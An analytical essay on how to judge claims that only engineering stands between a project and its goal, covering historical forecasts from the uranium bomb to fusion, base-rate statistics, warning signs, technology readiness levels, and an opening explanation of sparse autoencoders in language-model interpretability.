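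The committee stated the principle of the bomb correctly, and later measurements changed the estimate of how much uranium it needed but not how it worked. A stricter judge could still say that the committee was wrong to be so confident, because the physicists of 1941 knew less than the engineers of 1961 and the first controlled chain reaction came only in December 1942.

The war on cancer is harder to judge because Nixon implied that only engineering remained but never said so. If he was only promising a large research programme, he made no claim that the science was ready, and the Act did what he said it would. But his listeners had good reason to hear a stronger claim, because he had asked for a cure and had chosen as his models two projects whose basic physics was known before the government committed to them.

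## What base rate the cases give, and how far to trust it

Someone judging a new claim that only engineering remains can start from the share of similar claims that proved true. Nine such forecasts, including the one behind the war on cancer, have now been scored on whether their diagnosis was right.

### The claims together

In this table, "failed" is short for "failed because science remained" and "narrower" for "held for a narrower target".

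| Year | Claim | Diagnosis | Timetable | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | MAUD Committee: a uranium bomb by the end of 1943 | Held | Missed | 1.5 years |
| 1954 | Dostert: useful translation in several languages within five years | Failed | Missed | 11 years for rough translations, at least 55 for good ones |
| 1961 | Low's group at NASA: a Moon landing between 1968 and 1971 | Held | Met | None |
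| 1971 | Nixon: a cure for cancer | Failed | None given | – |
| 1980 | US Congress: a burning plasma by 1990 and a demonstration plant by about 2000 | Failed | Void | – |
| 1988 | Genome planners: the whole human sequence by 2005 | Narrower | Met for 92 per cent | 17 years for the rest |
| 2000 | Clinton and Collins: a transformation of medicine by 2020 | Failed | Missed | 6 years so far |
| c. 2005 | Baker: the structures of larger proteins | Failed | None given | – |
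| 2015 | Musk: cars that drive themselves anywhere by the end of 2017 | Narrower | Missed | 3 years for chosen cities, 9 so far for everywhere |
| 2018 | Microsoft: human parity in translating Chinese news | Narrower | None given | – |
| 2020 | Moult: the structures of single proteins | Held | None given | – |
| 2025 | IBM: the Starling quantum computer by 2029 | Unresolved | Open | – |
| 2026 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems: breakeven in SPARC | Unresolved | Open | – |
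| 2026 | Fusion companies: a working power plant | Unresolved | Open | – |

Only the first nine claims count towards the base rate. Microsoft and Moult were reporting results they already had, not making forecasts, and the last three claims are still unresolved. Urmson is missing from the table because he gave a date for self-driving cars without saying that the science was finished.

A strict scorer accepts only the claims that held as stated, which are those about the bomb and the Moon landing. A middling scorer also accepts the claims about the genome and self-driving cars, which held for a narrower target. A generous scorer resolves every serious doubt in the claimants' favor. This scorer also accepts Dostert's claim, because specialists could use the rough translations of the 1970s. The same scorer treats fusion and Baker's proteins as unresolved and excludes Nixon because he never said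 that the science was ready. That leaves six claims, of which only the medical promises of 2000 failed.

The raw share is a poor estimate when there are so few cases. If only two claims existed and both had held, the share would be 100 per cent, but nobody should be certain about the third. A common correction, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If k of n claims held, the estimate for the next one is

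(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimate assumes that, before anyone looks at the cases, every true success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After k successes in n cases, the probability of each rate is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The estimate is the average of that distribution, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is three-quarters for two successes out of two. Cutting 2.5 per cent of the probability off each end of the distribution leaves a 95 per cent interval.

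| Scoring | Claims that held | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 of 9 | 27 per cent | 7 to 56 per cent |
| Middling | 4 of 9 | 45 per cent | 19 to 74 per cent |
| Generous | 5 of 6 | 75 per cent | 42 to 96 per cent |

On the middling scoring, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 75 per cent. The cases make it unlikely that such claims nearly always hold or nearly always fail, but they don't show much more than that. A hundred cases with the same share of claims holding up would narrow the interval to between 35 and 54 per cent. More cases would not resolve the disagreement about scoring, however, and the estimate ranges from 27 to 75 per cent depending on which scoring is used.

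A funder who would be happy with most of a genome, or with driverless taxis in some cities, can reasonably use the middling figure. Anyone who needs the target met exactly as stated should use the strict one.

### Which way the errors run

The nine claims are not a random draw from all claims of this kind, as the intervals require, because people mostly remember dramatic successes and failures. Historians rarely write about a chemical company that said it needed only engineering to make a cheaper detergent and then made one. Leaving out obscure successes makes the rate too low, while leaving out obscure failures makes it too high. The missing successes probably outnumber the missing failures, since companies seldom build a factory for something they don't know how to make. But a detergent is a poor comparison for fusion power, so adding hundreds of such cases would not necessarily improve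 the estimate.

Ignoring unresolved claims tends to make the rate too high. A true claim is counted as soon as somebody reaches the target, but a false one can stay unresolved for decades if nobody identifies the missing discovery or if the money runs out first. The effect is limited here because the three unresolved claims in the table are recent. If all three eventually held, the middling estimate would be 57 per cent, and if all three failed it would be 36 per cent.

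Four of the nine claims come from biology and medicine, and three of those failed, compared with two of the other five. The large share of biology lowers the share of claims that held up. The nine claims also carry less information than nine independent ones would, because claims in one field can fail for the same reason. Ignorance of how genes control cells, for example, set back both the promise of 1971 and the promise of 2000. The intervals in the table are therefore too narrow.

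Hindsight also affects the scoring, because it makes successes look like pure engineering and failures look like missing science. American engineers eventually made a barrier that could separate uranium, so the barrier looks like an engineering problem. If they had never managed it, historians might well describe the problem as a gap in chemistry. Hindsight probably exaggerates the contrast between successes and failures more than it shifts the overall rate.

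### How to draw a better sample

A fair sample would be drawn from documents written before the outcomes were known. Researchers could take every budget request that American science agencies sent to Congress between 1950 and 2000, search for statements that a project needed no breakthrough, and pick a hundred of them at random. One group would record each target and deadline without looking up what happened. Specialists who had not seen the claims would list and date the discoveries behind each eventual solution. If an indispensable discovery came after the claim, the claim would count as wrong. Abandoned projects would stay in the published count as unresolved. The researchers would fix these rules before they began.

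*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) came fairly close to this design for forecasts in general. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned the study, chose most of the documents beforehand and registered the plan publicly. Mullins's team at Bryce Space and Technology took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including reports by the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. The team extracted as many forecasts as it could from each document, so it had little chance to favour the famous ones. Even with this careful design, it could establish what had happened for only 435 of the 769.

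### What studies of forecasts measured

Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 per cent. The technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37 per cent. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time and those based on expert opinion only 16 per cent, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report.

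Six timetables in the combined table have come due, and two of them would also pass if we count the genome planners' 92 per cent as a success. That share is close to Mullins's figure, but six timetables are too few for the agreement to mean much.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, cite that study's success rates as 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 per cent for longer ones, using the same 30 per cent allowance. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) reports that a related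 2012 study of 1,055 technology forecasts also found that short-term forecasts and numerical trends did best. Mullins looked only at long-term forecasts and found no further decline as the horizon grew, with success rates of 34 per cent at ten years and 36 per cent beyond twenty.

All these success rates are for predictions about timing. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. This is the closest thing to evidence on claims that only engineering remains, and it is a reason to take experts more seriously when they call something possible than when they give a date. But it doesn't show that experts can tell whether scientific problems remain, because an event may happen only after a discovery nobody expected.

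Open Philanthropy warned against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's numbers. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, so it marked some forecasts wrong for odd reasons. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

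Kott and Perconti got a much higher figure, an average score of 0.76, from their own set of 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020. They took the forecasts from five works of the 1990s, one of which was a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, mostly as 0 or 1. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they again put the accuracy at 76 per cent or better.

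Kott and Perconti's test was easier to pass. A forecast counted as true if anyone in the world had demonstrated, sold or fielded the system at any time up to 2020, even as an experiment. The test therefore measures whether people reached a target by a deadline, but not whether they needed new science to reach it. Kott and Perconti also point out that they did not count the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee. This omission matters a great deal here, because anyone who wrongly claims that only engineering remains has failed to foresee that new science is needed.

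*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports a similar gap between computing and other fields. A panel rated 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. It judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication. The paper suggests this is because computing already had steady trends in cost and performance in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

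Muehlhauser (2019) looked at several of these studies for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. For example, a 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses by 2000 could mean a universal vaccine or merely the wide use of ordinary ones. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Some questions, such as whether the world's population will stay above five billion, are much easier than others, so a group that scored 76 per cent on one list did not necessarily forecast better than a group that scored 35 per cent on another.

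### Hard work and missing ideas

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. They reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, most often 15 to 25 years ahead. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it showed whether the person making the prediction was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. As a result, several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

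When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by occupation, 54 per cent of those from people working on human-level AI gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those from other AI researchers. The comparison of experts with non-experts is not worth using, and the rest of the data is only about timetables.

Armstrong and Sotala draw a more useful distinction in the same paper between "grind", meaning hard work and money, and insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. They argue that people predict grind fairly well and insight badly, so a forecast that assumes only grind remains deserves little trust until the forecaster has shown that no insight is missing.

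Even when a project needs no new science, it usually runs late or over budget. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that only 8.5 per cent of some 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. The projects included railways, dams and computer systems, and very few of them depended on a scientific discovery that had yet to be made.

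Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting, which builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Planners usually add up the expected cost and duration of each step, which leaves out problems they haven't imagined. In reference-class forecasting, they look at how far the results of similar finished projects differed from the plans, and adjust their own estimate to match. Under British guidance from 2004, rail planners were to add 57 per cent to their estimated cost if they wanted an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget.

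That works because there are many finished railways and they resemble each other. A new claim about, say, quantum computers has no obvious class. Comparing it with all nine claims gives a central estimate of 45 per cent, and comparing it with only the five outside biology gives 57. Someone could also compare it with just the bomb and the Moon landing, as Nixon did with cancer. Choosing a smaller class makes it easier to get the answer one wants.

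### Updating on a declaration by insiders

A base rate is only a starting point, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of each later adjustment. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose insiders, meaning people who work on the problem themselves, have declared that only engineering remains. All nine cases had such a declaration, so the base rate already includes it, and the only new information is that this one came from insiders.

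On the middling scoring, insiders made all four of the claims that held. Of the five that failed, Dostert, Baker and Collins were insiders, while Nixon and Congress were not. Laplace's correction puts the chance that a declaration comes from insiders at 5/6 for a true claim and 4/7 for a false one, a ratio of about 1.46. The old odds are 5 to 6, or 0.83:

0.83 × 1.46 = 1.22, and 1.22 / (1 + 1.22) = 0.55

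The estimate rises from 45 to 55 per cent. Even this small gain depends on counting Congress as an outsider, which is debatable because it acted on the advice of fusion experts. If its claim is counted as an insider's, the ratio falls to 1.17 and the estimate to 49 per cent.

Insiders' declarations are weak evidence because insiders make them readily, whether they turn out to be right or wrong. An admission by a rival who stood to lose money from it would be stronger evidence. If rivals made such an admission in 30 per cent of the cases where a claim was true and in 5 per cent of those where it was false, the likelihood ratio would be 6, and an admission would raise the estimate from 45 to 83 per cent.

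### Whether the remaining time equals the elapsed time

A much cruder way to forecast is to assume that the rest of a project will take as long as it has taken so far. Turchi, a physicist with 60 years in the field, says in his letter *Fusion power's future* (2022) that fusion has behaved like this. In his account, the promised wait for a reactor has grown with the age of the research, from one decade to two, then three, and now perhaps more than five.

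The rule has some logic. If an observer comes across a project at a random moment in its life, that moment is equally likely to fall in the first half or the second, so there is an even chance that the remaining time is shorter than the elapsed time. More generally, the chance that the project needs more than r times the elapsed time to finish is 1 / (1 + r). For example, a programme that has run for 20 years has a one-in-three chance of needing more than another 40.

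If the rule worked for the nine claims, about half should have needed less time after the claim was made than before. The figures are in years.

| Claim | Starting point | Elapsed | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, 1941 | Discovery of fission, 1938 | 3 | 4 |
| Translation, 1954 | Weaver's proposal, 1949 | 5 | 16 for rough translations, at least 60 for good ones |
| Moon landing, 1961 | Founding of NASA, 1958 | 3 | 8 |
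| Cancer, 1971 | Founding of the National Cancer Institute, 1937 | 34 | More than 55 |
| Fusion, 1980 | Start of the American programme, 1951 | 29 | More than 46 |
| Genome, 1988 | First meeting, 1985 | 3 | 15 for 92 per cent, 34 for the whole |
| Genomic medicine, 2000 | Start of the genome project, 1990 | 10 | More than 26 |
| Proteins, c. 2005 | Anfinsen's experiments, late 1950s | About 45 | 15 |
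| Driving, 2015 | Start of Google's project, 2009 | 6 | 5 for chosen cities, more than 11 for everywhere |

Only proteins and driving in chosen cities needed less time. If the true chance were one half, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would occur about 9 per cent of the time, so the rule was probably too optimistic. This is surprising, because one might expect people to announce that the science is finished when a project is near its end.

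The starting points are debatable, however. If the count for the Moon landing starts with Tsiolkovsky's rocket formula of 1903, 58 years had passed by 1961, and the landing came far sooner than the rule suggests.

The rule also did no better overall than the claimants. Its predictions were closer than Congress's on fusion and Musk's on driving, about as good as the claimants' on the bomb and translation, and worse than theirs on the Moon landing, the genome and genomic medicine. In 1988 it would have predicted a complete human genome by 1991, when laboratories had barely begun the work. The rule is most useful for an old programme without a credible plan, and nearly useless for a young one with a good plan.

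Fusion no longer fits Turchi's pattern very well. By 2022 the American programme was 71 years old, but the forecasts that Takeda and colleagues collected put a first plant less than 18 years away. Turchi himself gives electric rocket propulsion as an exception. People used to say that it was always thirty years away too, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He thinks it helped that engineers could build and test new versions quickly, which the size and cost of fusion machines have so far prevented.

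## Which warning signs separate the claims that held from those that failed

A base rate gives a careful plan and a careless one the same starting estimate. To tell them apart, a funder needs warning signs, which are features that are visible at the time of a claim and more common among claims that failed.

### Three rules for technological fixes

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed a short list of features to help governments recognise social problems that research could solve fairly quickly, in "Three rules for technological fixes" (Nature, 2008). They mainly compared vaccination, where research has been very successful, with teaching children to read, where it mostly hasn't.

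Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule for technological fixes is that the technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine meets this rule because nearly everything needed to prevent the disease is in the syringe. *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, from ASU News, quotes them as saying that vaccination works despite a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health care system. The results of a reading method depend on the teacher, the child and the school, so a method that works in one classroom may not work in the next.

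People must also be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Pielke reports in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that polio cases in the United States fell from a peak of almost 58,000 a year in the early 1950s to none in 2000. Sarewitz and Nelson found no comparable evidence that the teaching of reading had improved, even over a century.

Finally, research contributes most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. The first vaccine came from trial and error and folk wisdom more than two hundred years ago, and researchers have been building on it ever since. No method of teaching reading has dominated long enough to become such a core. When a problem doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson thought funders should describe the work as long-term research with "a significant chance of failure".

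Vaccines are an unusually favourable example. Sarewitz himself called them "an exception, not an exemplar" in *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). Most problems fall between vaccination and reading, and the rules are harder to apply to them.

Sarewitz and Nelson's own application of their rules to climate change shows how hard the rules are to use. According to *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill's blog post about their article, they recommended research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. That advice has held up poorly. Solar panels have become more than 90 per cent cheaper since 2008, while air-capture plants still remove far less than a thousandth of the carbon dioxide that people emit. Yet solar cells arguably met all three rules in 2008. They turn sunlight directly into electricity, their output can be measured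 with a meter, and engineers had been improving the same basic design since the 1950s.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz point out in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a theory of how it worked or an existing device to improve. Almudi and colleagues suggest using the rules to screen out unpromising options. Experts would score each option from 0 to 1 on each of the three rules, and a formula, such as multiplying the scores, would give an option zero overall if it scored zero on any rule. Even this modest use of the rules can exclude options that would succeed, as it would have excluded Volta's battery.

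The rules also give mixed results on the nine forecasts behind the base rate. They would have cast doubt on Nixon's cure for cancer, because no treatment could target a cause that biologists didn't yet know. But fusion in 1980 did well on all three rules. Fusing nuclei releases energy directly, the gain is a clear measure of success, and the tokamak was a standard machine that laboratories were steadily improving. The uranium bomb did worse, because in 1941 nobody had produced a chain reaction to improve on. The rules don't cover whether a larger version will behave like the small one, which was the main thing fusion researchers didn't know.

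### Nine signs and nine claims

The cases suggest nine candidate signs. In the table, a dot means the claim had the sign. The first four claims held, at least for a narrower target, and the other five failed. "Medicine" stands for the promises Clinton and Collins made in 2000.

| Sign | Bomb | Moon | Genome | Driving | Translation | Cancer | Fusion | Medicine | Proteins | Held | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
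| Demonstration much smaller or easier than the target | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| No clear outside test of success | – | – | – | ● | ● | – | – | ● | – | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| No quantitative model linking results so far to the target | – | – | – | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 1 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| An essential part never shown to work | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
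| Open-ended conditions of use | – | – | – | ● | ● | ● | – | ● | – | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Target later redefined | – | – | ● | ● | ● | – | ● | – | – | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Money named as the only limit | – | – | – | – | – | ● | ● | – | – | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Speaker needed funding | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | ● | ● | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Informed insiders doubted the claim | – | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 |

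### Signs that appear almost everywhere

All nine claimants extrapolated from something much smaller or easier than the target. The human genome is about 60,000 times as long as the virus that laboratories had struggled to sequence before the Human Genome Project began. The gap between Dostert's sixty sentences and a library of Russian journals was no more alarming. Extrapolation is nearly useless as a warning sign because anyone who had already demonstrated the result at full scale would have nothing left to forecast.

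Unproven parts are almost as common a warning sign. The MAUD Committee had no working separation plant, and NASA had never brought a spacecraft back from the Moon. Baker's claim is the exception, because it failed even though his program had performed the whole task on small proteins.

The need for funding doesn't separate the claims either. Genome promoters were asking for $3 billion, and they were right that laboratories could sequence most of the genome. Congress is the only claimant that didn't need funding, because it controls the money, but it relied on fusion experts who did. A funder has good reason to check a claim more carefully when the speaker stands to gain from it. But nearly everyone who knows enough to make such a claim works in the field and hopes for money, so the motive is little help in judging whether the claim is true.

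Insiders expressed doubts about seven of the nine claims. Urmson, for example, said in March 2016 that self-driving cars might be three years away or thirty. Patrick Blackett, a physicist on the MAUD Committee, also dissented in 1941, but he objected to the timetable, not the science, so the bomb is unmarked in the table.

The doubters' reasons are more useful than the fact that they doubted. Baltimore's estimate that the human genome would take 100 years was an objection about speed, which better machines could improve. Bar-Hillel and Spiegelman each correctly identified missing knowledge. Green did the same for the genome's long repeats, which were the part the project could not finish.

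The claim that only engineering remains can still hold when there is a specific gap. Low's group had a plan for closing the gaps that remained before astronauts could reach the Moon. Nixon had no equivalent plan for finding out what makes a cell cancerous, and could hardly have had one.

### Signs that seem to discriminate

The lack of a quantitative model is the warning sign that best separates the claims. All five claims that failed lacked one, compared with only one of the four that held. The Moon and genome planners had formulas to calculate the size of the job, but Dostert could not calculate how well a hundred rules would translate a new article.

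A model can be useful even when its first answers are badly wrong. Early estimates of the bomb's critical mass were far too low, but physicists knew which quantities it depended on, so they could correct the estimates with better measurements. Nobody could have corrected Collins's forecast in the same way, because he had no formula connecting a finished genome to a number of cured patients.

The mark for fusion is debatable. Physicists in 1980 had rules for how confinement changed with a tokamak's size, and the Buchsbaum panel thought those rules were good enough. The table counts the model as missing because nobody had measured confinement under the strong heating that a reactor needs. By an equally strict standard, the MAUD Committee might not have had a model either, since it had poor data on the fast neutrons that drive a bomb. Someone who didn't know how the two projects ended might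 well have given them the same mark.

Open-ended conditions of use are a weaker warning sign, found in three of the five claims that failed and one of the four that held. The one that held was Musk's. His cars were meant to cope with any road in any weather, but the companies that succeeded limited theirs to mapped streets in chosen cities, with people on call to help. Translation developed in a similar way, since the early systems worked best on narrow material such as weather forecasts. An open-ended target may therefore be a sign that builders will reach only part of it.

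Musk's claim was scored "held for a narrower target" and Dostert's "failed because science remained", but both have the same marks in the table, so no rule based on these nine signs could classify both correctly. The outcomes are more alike than the scores, though, because a generous scorer would accept the rough translations of the 1970s as a narrower target for Dostert's claim.

Only Nixon and Congress treated money as the main or only limit, and both claims failed. This is weak evidence that the sign predicts failure, because two claims picked at random from the nine would both be failures 28 per cent of the time. Johnson also came close to blaming a lack of will and resources when he wrote to Kennedy about the Moon, and that programme succeeded.

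A redefined target can't help forecast whether a claim will hold, because it appears only after the claim is made. It is also a partly circular warning sign, since "held for a narrower target" describes much the same thing. It can still help someone following a project already under way. If the builders quietly replace the promised machine with a smaller one, as had happened in fusion by 1983, they have probably learned something discouraging about the money or the science.

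An outside test doesn't do much to separate the forecasts that held from those that failed. Fusion had a clear measure of success, which later showed that TFTR had fallen short, but nobody could have used it in 1980 to predict that. Such tests are much better for checking claims that something already works, such as Moult's and Microsoft's.

### Why the table proves little

Predicting failure whenever a model is missing gives the right answer for eight of the nine claims, all but Musk's. But there were many signs to choose from, so one of them could fit this well by chance.

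Suppose somebody invents a meaningless sign and tosses a coin to decide whether each claim has it. There are 2⁹, or 512, possible patterns of marks. One matches the outcomes perfectly and nine others match all but one, so the chance of doing at least this well is 10/512, or about 2 per cent. With nine such signs, the chance that at least one does this well is

1 − (1 − 10/512)⁹ ≈ 0.16

With thirty signs, the chance is about 45 per cent. The table lists only nine, but a historian who reads the cases in detail will consider and drop many others. A rule chosen to suit a few known cases picks up their accidents as well as any real pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. For example, claims made in even-numbered years mostly failed. Predicting failure for even years and success for odd ones gets six of the nine cases right, as many as the sign of open-ended conditions does.

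The marks are not independent of the outcomes either. The signs came from the same cases the table tests them on, and anyone marking the table already knows which projects worked, which makes it easy to remember the rocket formula as a good model and the tokamak rules as a poor one.

Taken at face value, the lack of a model would be strong evidence that a claim will fail. With Laplace's correction, the chance of lacking a model is 2/6 for a claim that holds and 6/7 for one that fails. A starting estimate of 45 per cent that a claim will hold would then fall to 24 per cent without a model and rise to 80 per cent with one. Both adjustments are too large, because the same nine claims were used to find the sign and to estimate its accuracy. A model does let people find out early that they are wrong, which is an independent reason to take the sign seriously, but it justifies only a modest adjustment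 of no specific size.

A proper test of the warning signs needs claims not already examined here, which researchers could take from the random sample of old budget requests described with the base rate. Two people who don't know the outcomes would independently mark which signs each claim shows. Comparing their answers would show whether the signs are clear enough for them to agree.

Suppose a sign really appears in 40 per cent of claims that hold and 80 per cent of claims that fail. The researchers would need about 76 claims with known outcomes, half that held and half that failed, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference while testing nine signs at once. Mullins's team could establish the outcomes of only 57 per cent of the forecasts it collected. At that rate, the researchers would have to collect about 135 claims.

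Unresolved claims offer a smaller test of this sign. Commonwealth Fusion Systems can base its forecast for SPARC on decades of measurements in strongly heated plasma, and IBM can calculate how error correction should improve as it adds qubits. Both companies therefore have a quantitative model, so both claims should hold if the sign is reliable. If either claim fails because of a missing discovery, the sign will look much less reliable.

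### Technology readiness levels

Engineers have a standard scale for judging how mature a technology is, called technology readiness levels. NASA devised it in the 1970s, and it now runs from 1 to 9. The *TRA Guide*, a 2020 manual from GAO, which audits federal programmes, describes level 1 as roughly a paper study of the basic idea and level 4 as a laboratory demonstration. At level 6, developers have demonstrated a system in a relevant environment, one that reproduces the important stresses of real use. At level 9, the finished product has worked in real use.

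Level 6 on the technology readiness scale is the closest thing to an official point at which only engineering remains. According to the manual, a technology at that level is "beyond the reliance of science and technology investment" and depends on standard engineering practice. GAO recommended the scale to the Defense Department in 1999, and a later law required major programmes to reach level 6 before system design (Linick 2017, *Technology Readiness Level*).

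The 1999 recommendation came from GAO's *Best Practices*, a study of how military and commercial developers handled new technology. The manual reproduces some of its results:

| Product | Readiness of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101 per cent | 120 per cent |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88 per cent | 62 per cent |
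| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

The two products with immature technology were Army weapons and the other two were commercial, so the table can't separate the effect of immaturity from the effect of having the Pentagon as a customer. GAO also warns that changes in the Comanche's scope and funding caused some of its trouble.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a larger comparison, avoids this problem because it covers only military systems. It assessed 62 weapon programmes. Costs had risen by 32.3 per cent in those that began development with immature technologies and by 2.6 per cent in those that began with mature ones. Only 16 per cent of the systems had fully mature technologies at the start. Immaturity may still not explain the whole difference, since the most ambitious weapons tend to have the newest technology and would probably overrun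 for other reasons too.

Officials have known about this pattern for decades and still start programmes before their technologies are mature. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers a Pentagon route for projects meant to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies. Eight of those 18 were still on the route, and seven of the eight still had immature technologies. The F-15EX fighter began at level 7 or higher and went into full production within five years, but it was also a much easier project because it updated an aircraft that first flew in 1972.

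Competition for money is part of the explanation. GAO told Congress that programme managers have an incentive to promise features that rely on immature technology, because a new weapon must look much better than existing ones to win support.

The same pressure can affect the ratings. In one Army missile programme, the contractors Raytheon and Lockheed Martin rated some technologies as more mature than the programme office did, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Officials could not say definitely why, but thought the contractors might have interpreted maturity "in less restrictive terms". GAO's manual recommends independent assessors for this reason, and notes that a rating may stay valid for only one to six months. Further testing can also lower a rating, as it did for one technology on a weather satellite.

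High readiness levels don't guarantee a smooth project. *Review and Analysis of GAO Reports on Major Weapon Systems* (McKeon, 2012) followed eight weapon programmes through nine years of audits. Six had large delays and overruns after their technologies were rated mature, and McKeon concluded that readiness levels were not a good indicator of performance. Eight troubled programmes can't disprove an average difference across 62, but they show how much can go wrong after level 6. For example, mature parts may not work together, and McKeon found that the audits often neglected software.

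Assessors can also rate only technologies that somebody has listed. Since 2018, eleven of the Pentagon's rapid programmes have started without identifying any critical technologies, and some later found they did have some. In 1980, an assessor of fusion could have rated the magnets, the heaters and the vacuum vessel, but would have missed something important, the H-mode, because nobody had discovered it yet.

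The scale has a more basic limit as a test of whether science remains, because it measures how far a technology has come but not how hard the next step will be. The uranium bomb in 1941 and the cure for cancer in 1971 would both have rated far below level 6, but only the bomb could be built on known principles. GAO's manual describes a supplementary method, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, that assesses the next step more directly. Assessors list the work needed to reach the next level, estimate its cost and duration, and judge how likely it is to prove impossible. That last judgement still depends on experts recognising what they don't know.

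## Interpreting language models: the claim of 2023 and its test up to the end of 2025

A readiness rating depends on a list of parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, have had trouble making such a list for language models. They can read every number inside a model and know the arithmetic that connects the numbers, but they don't know which groups of numbers do a job that a person could describe. In October 2023 Anthropic reported that it had found better parts to work with, and concluded that the main remaining obstacle was engineering.

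### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A network's most obvious parts are its neurons, simple units that each produce a number, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word the network reads. Most neurons respond to more than one kind of text, so researchers can't simply label them one by one. One neuron described in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Anthropic's claim, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, requests for web pages and Korean text.

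The usual explanation, which some researchers disputed in 2026, is superposition. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as Korean text. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons and using each neuron for several features. This works as long as few features are active at once.

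Suppose a network has two neurons but three features. Hebrew activates the first neuron, DNA sequences activate the second, and legal language activates both in the ratio 3 to 4. If the activations are 3 and 4, the text might be legal language, or it might contain both Hebrew and DNA. Legal language is the better guess, because hardly any text mixes Hebrew with DNA.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to make such guesses. It rewrites the first network's activations, x, as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

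x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is one feature's mix of neurons, scaled to length 1, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, which can't be negative. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, which is large if the sum is a poor copy of the activations. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which increases when many features are used at once. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two.

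In the example, the directions are (1, 0) for Hebrew, (0, 1) for DNA and (0.6, 0.8) for legal language, and b is zero. Five units of legal language reproduce the activations (3, 4) exactly, but so do three units of Hebrew plus four of DNA. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for legal language and 0.7 for Hebrew plus DNA, so training favours legal language. Training does not label the features, so researchers work out what each one means afterwards by reading the text on which it is active.

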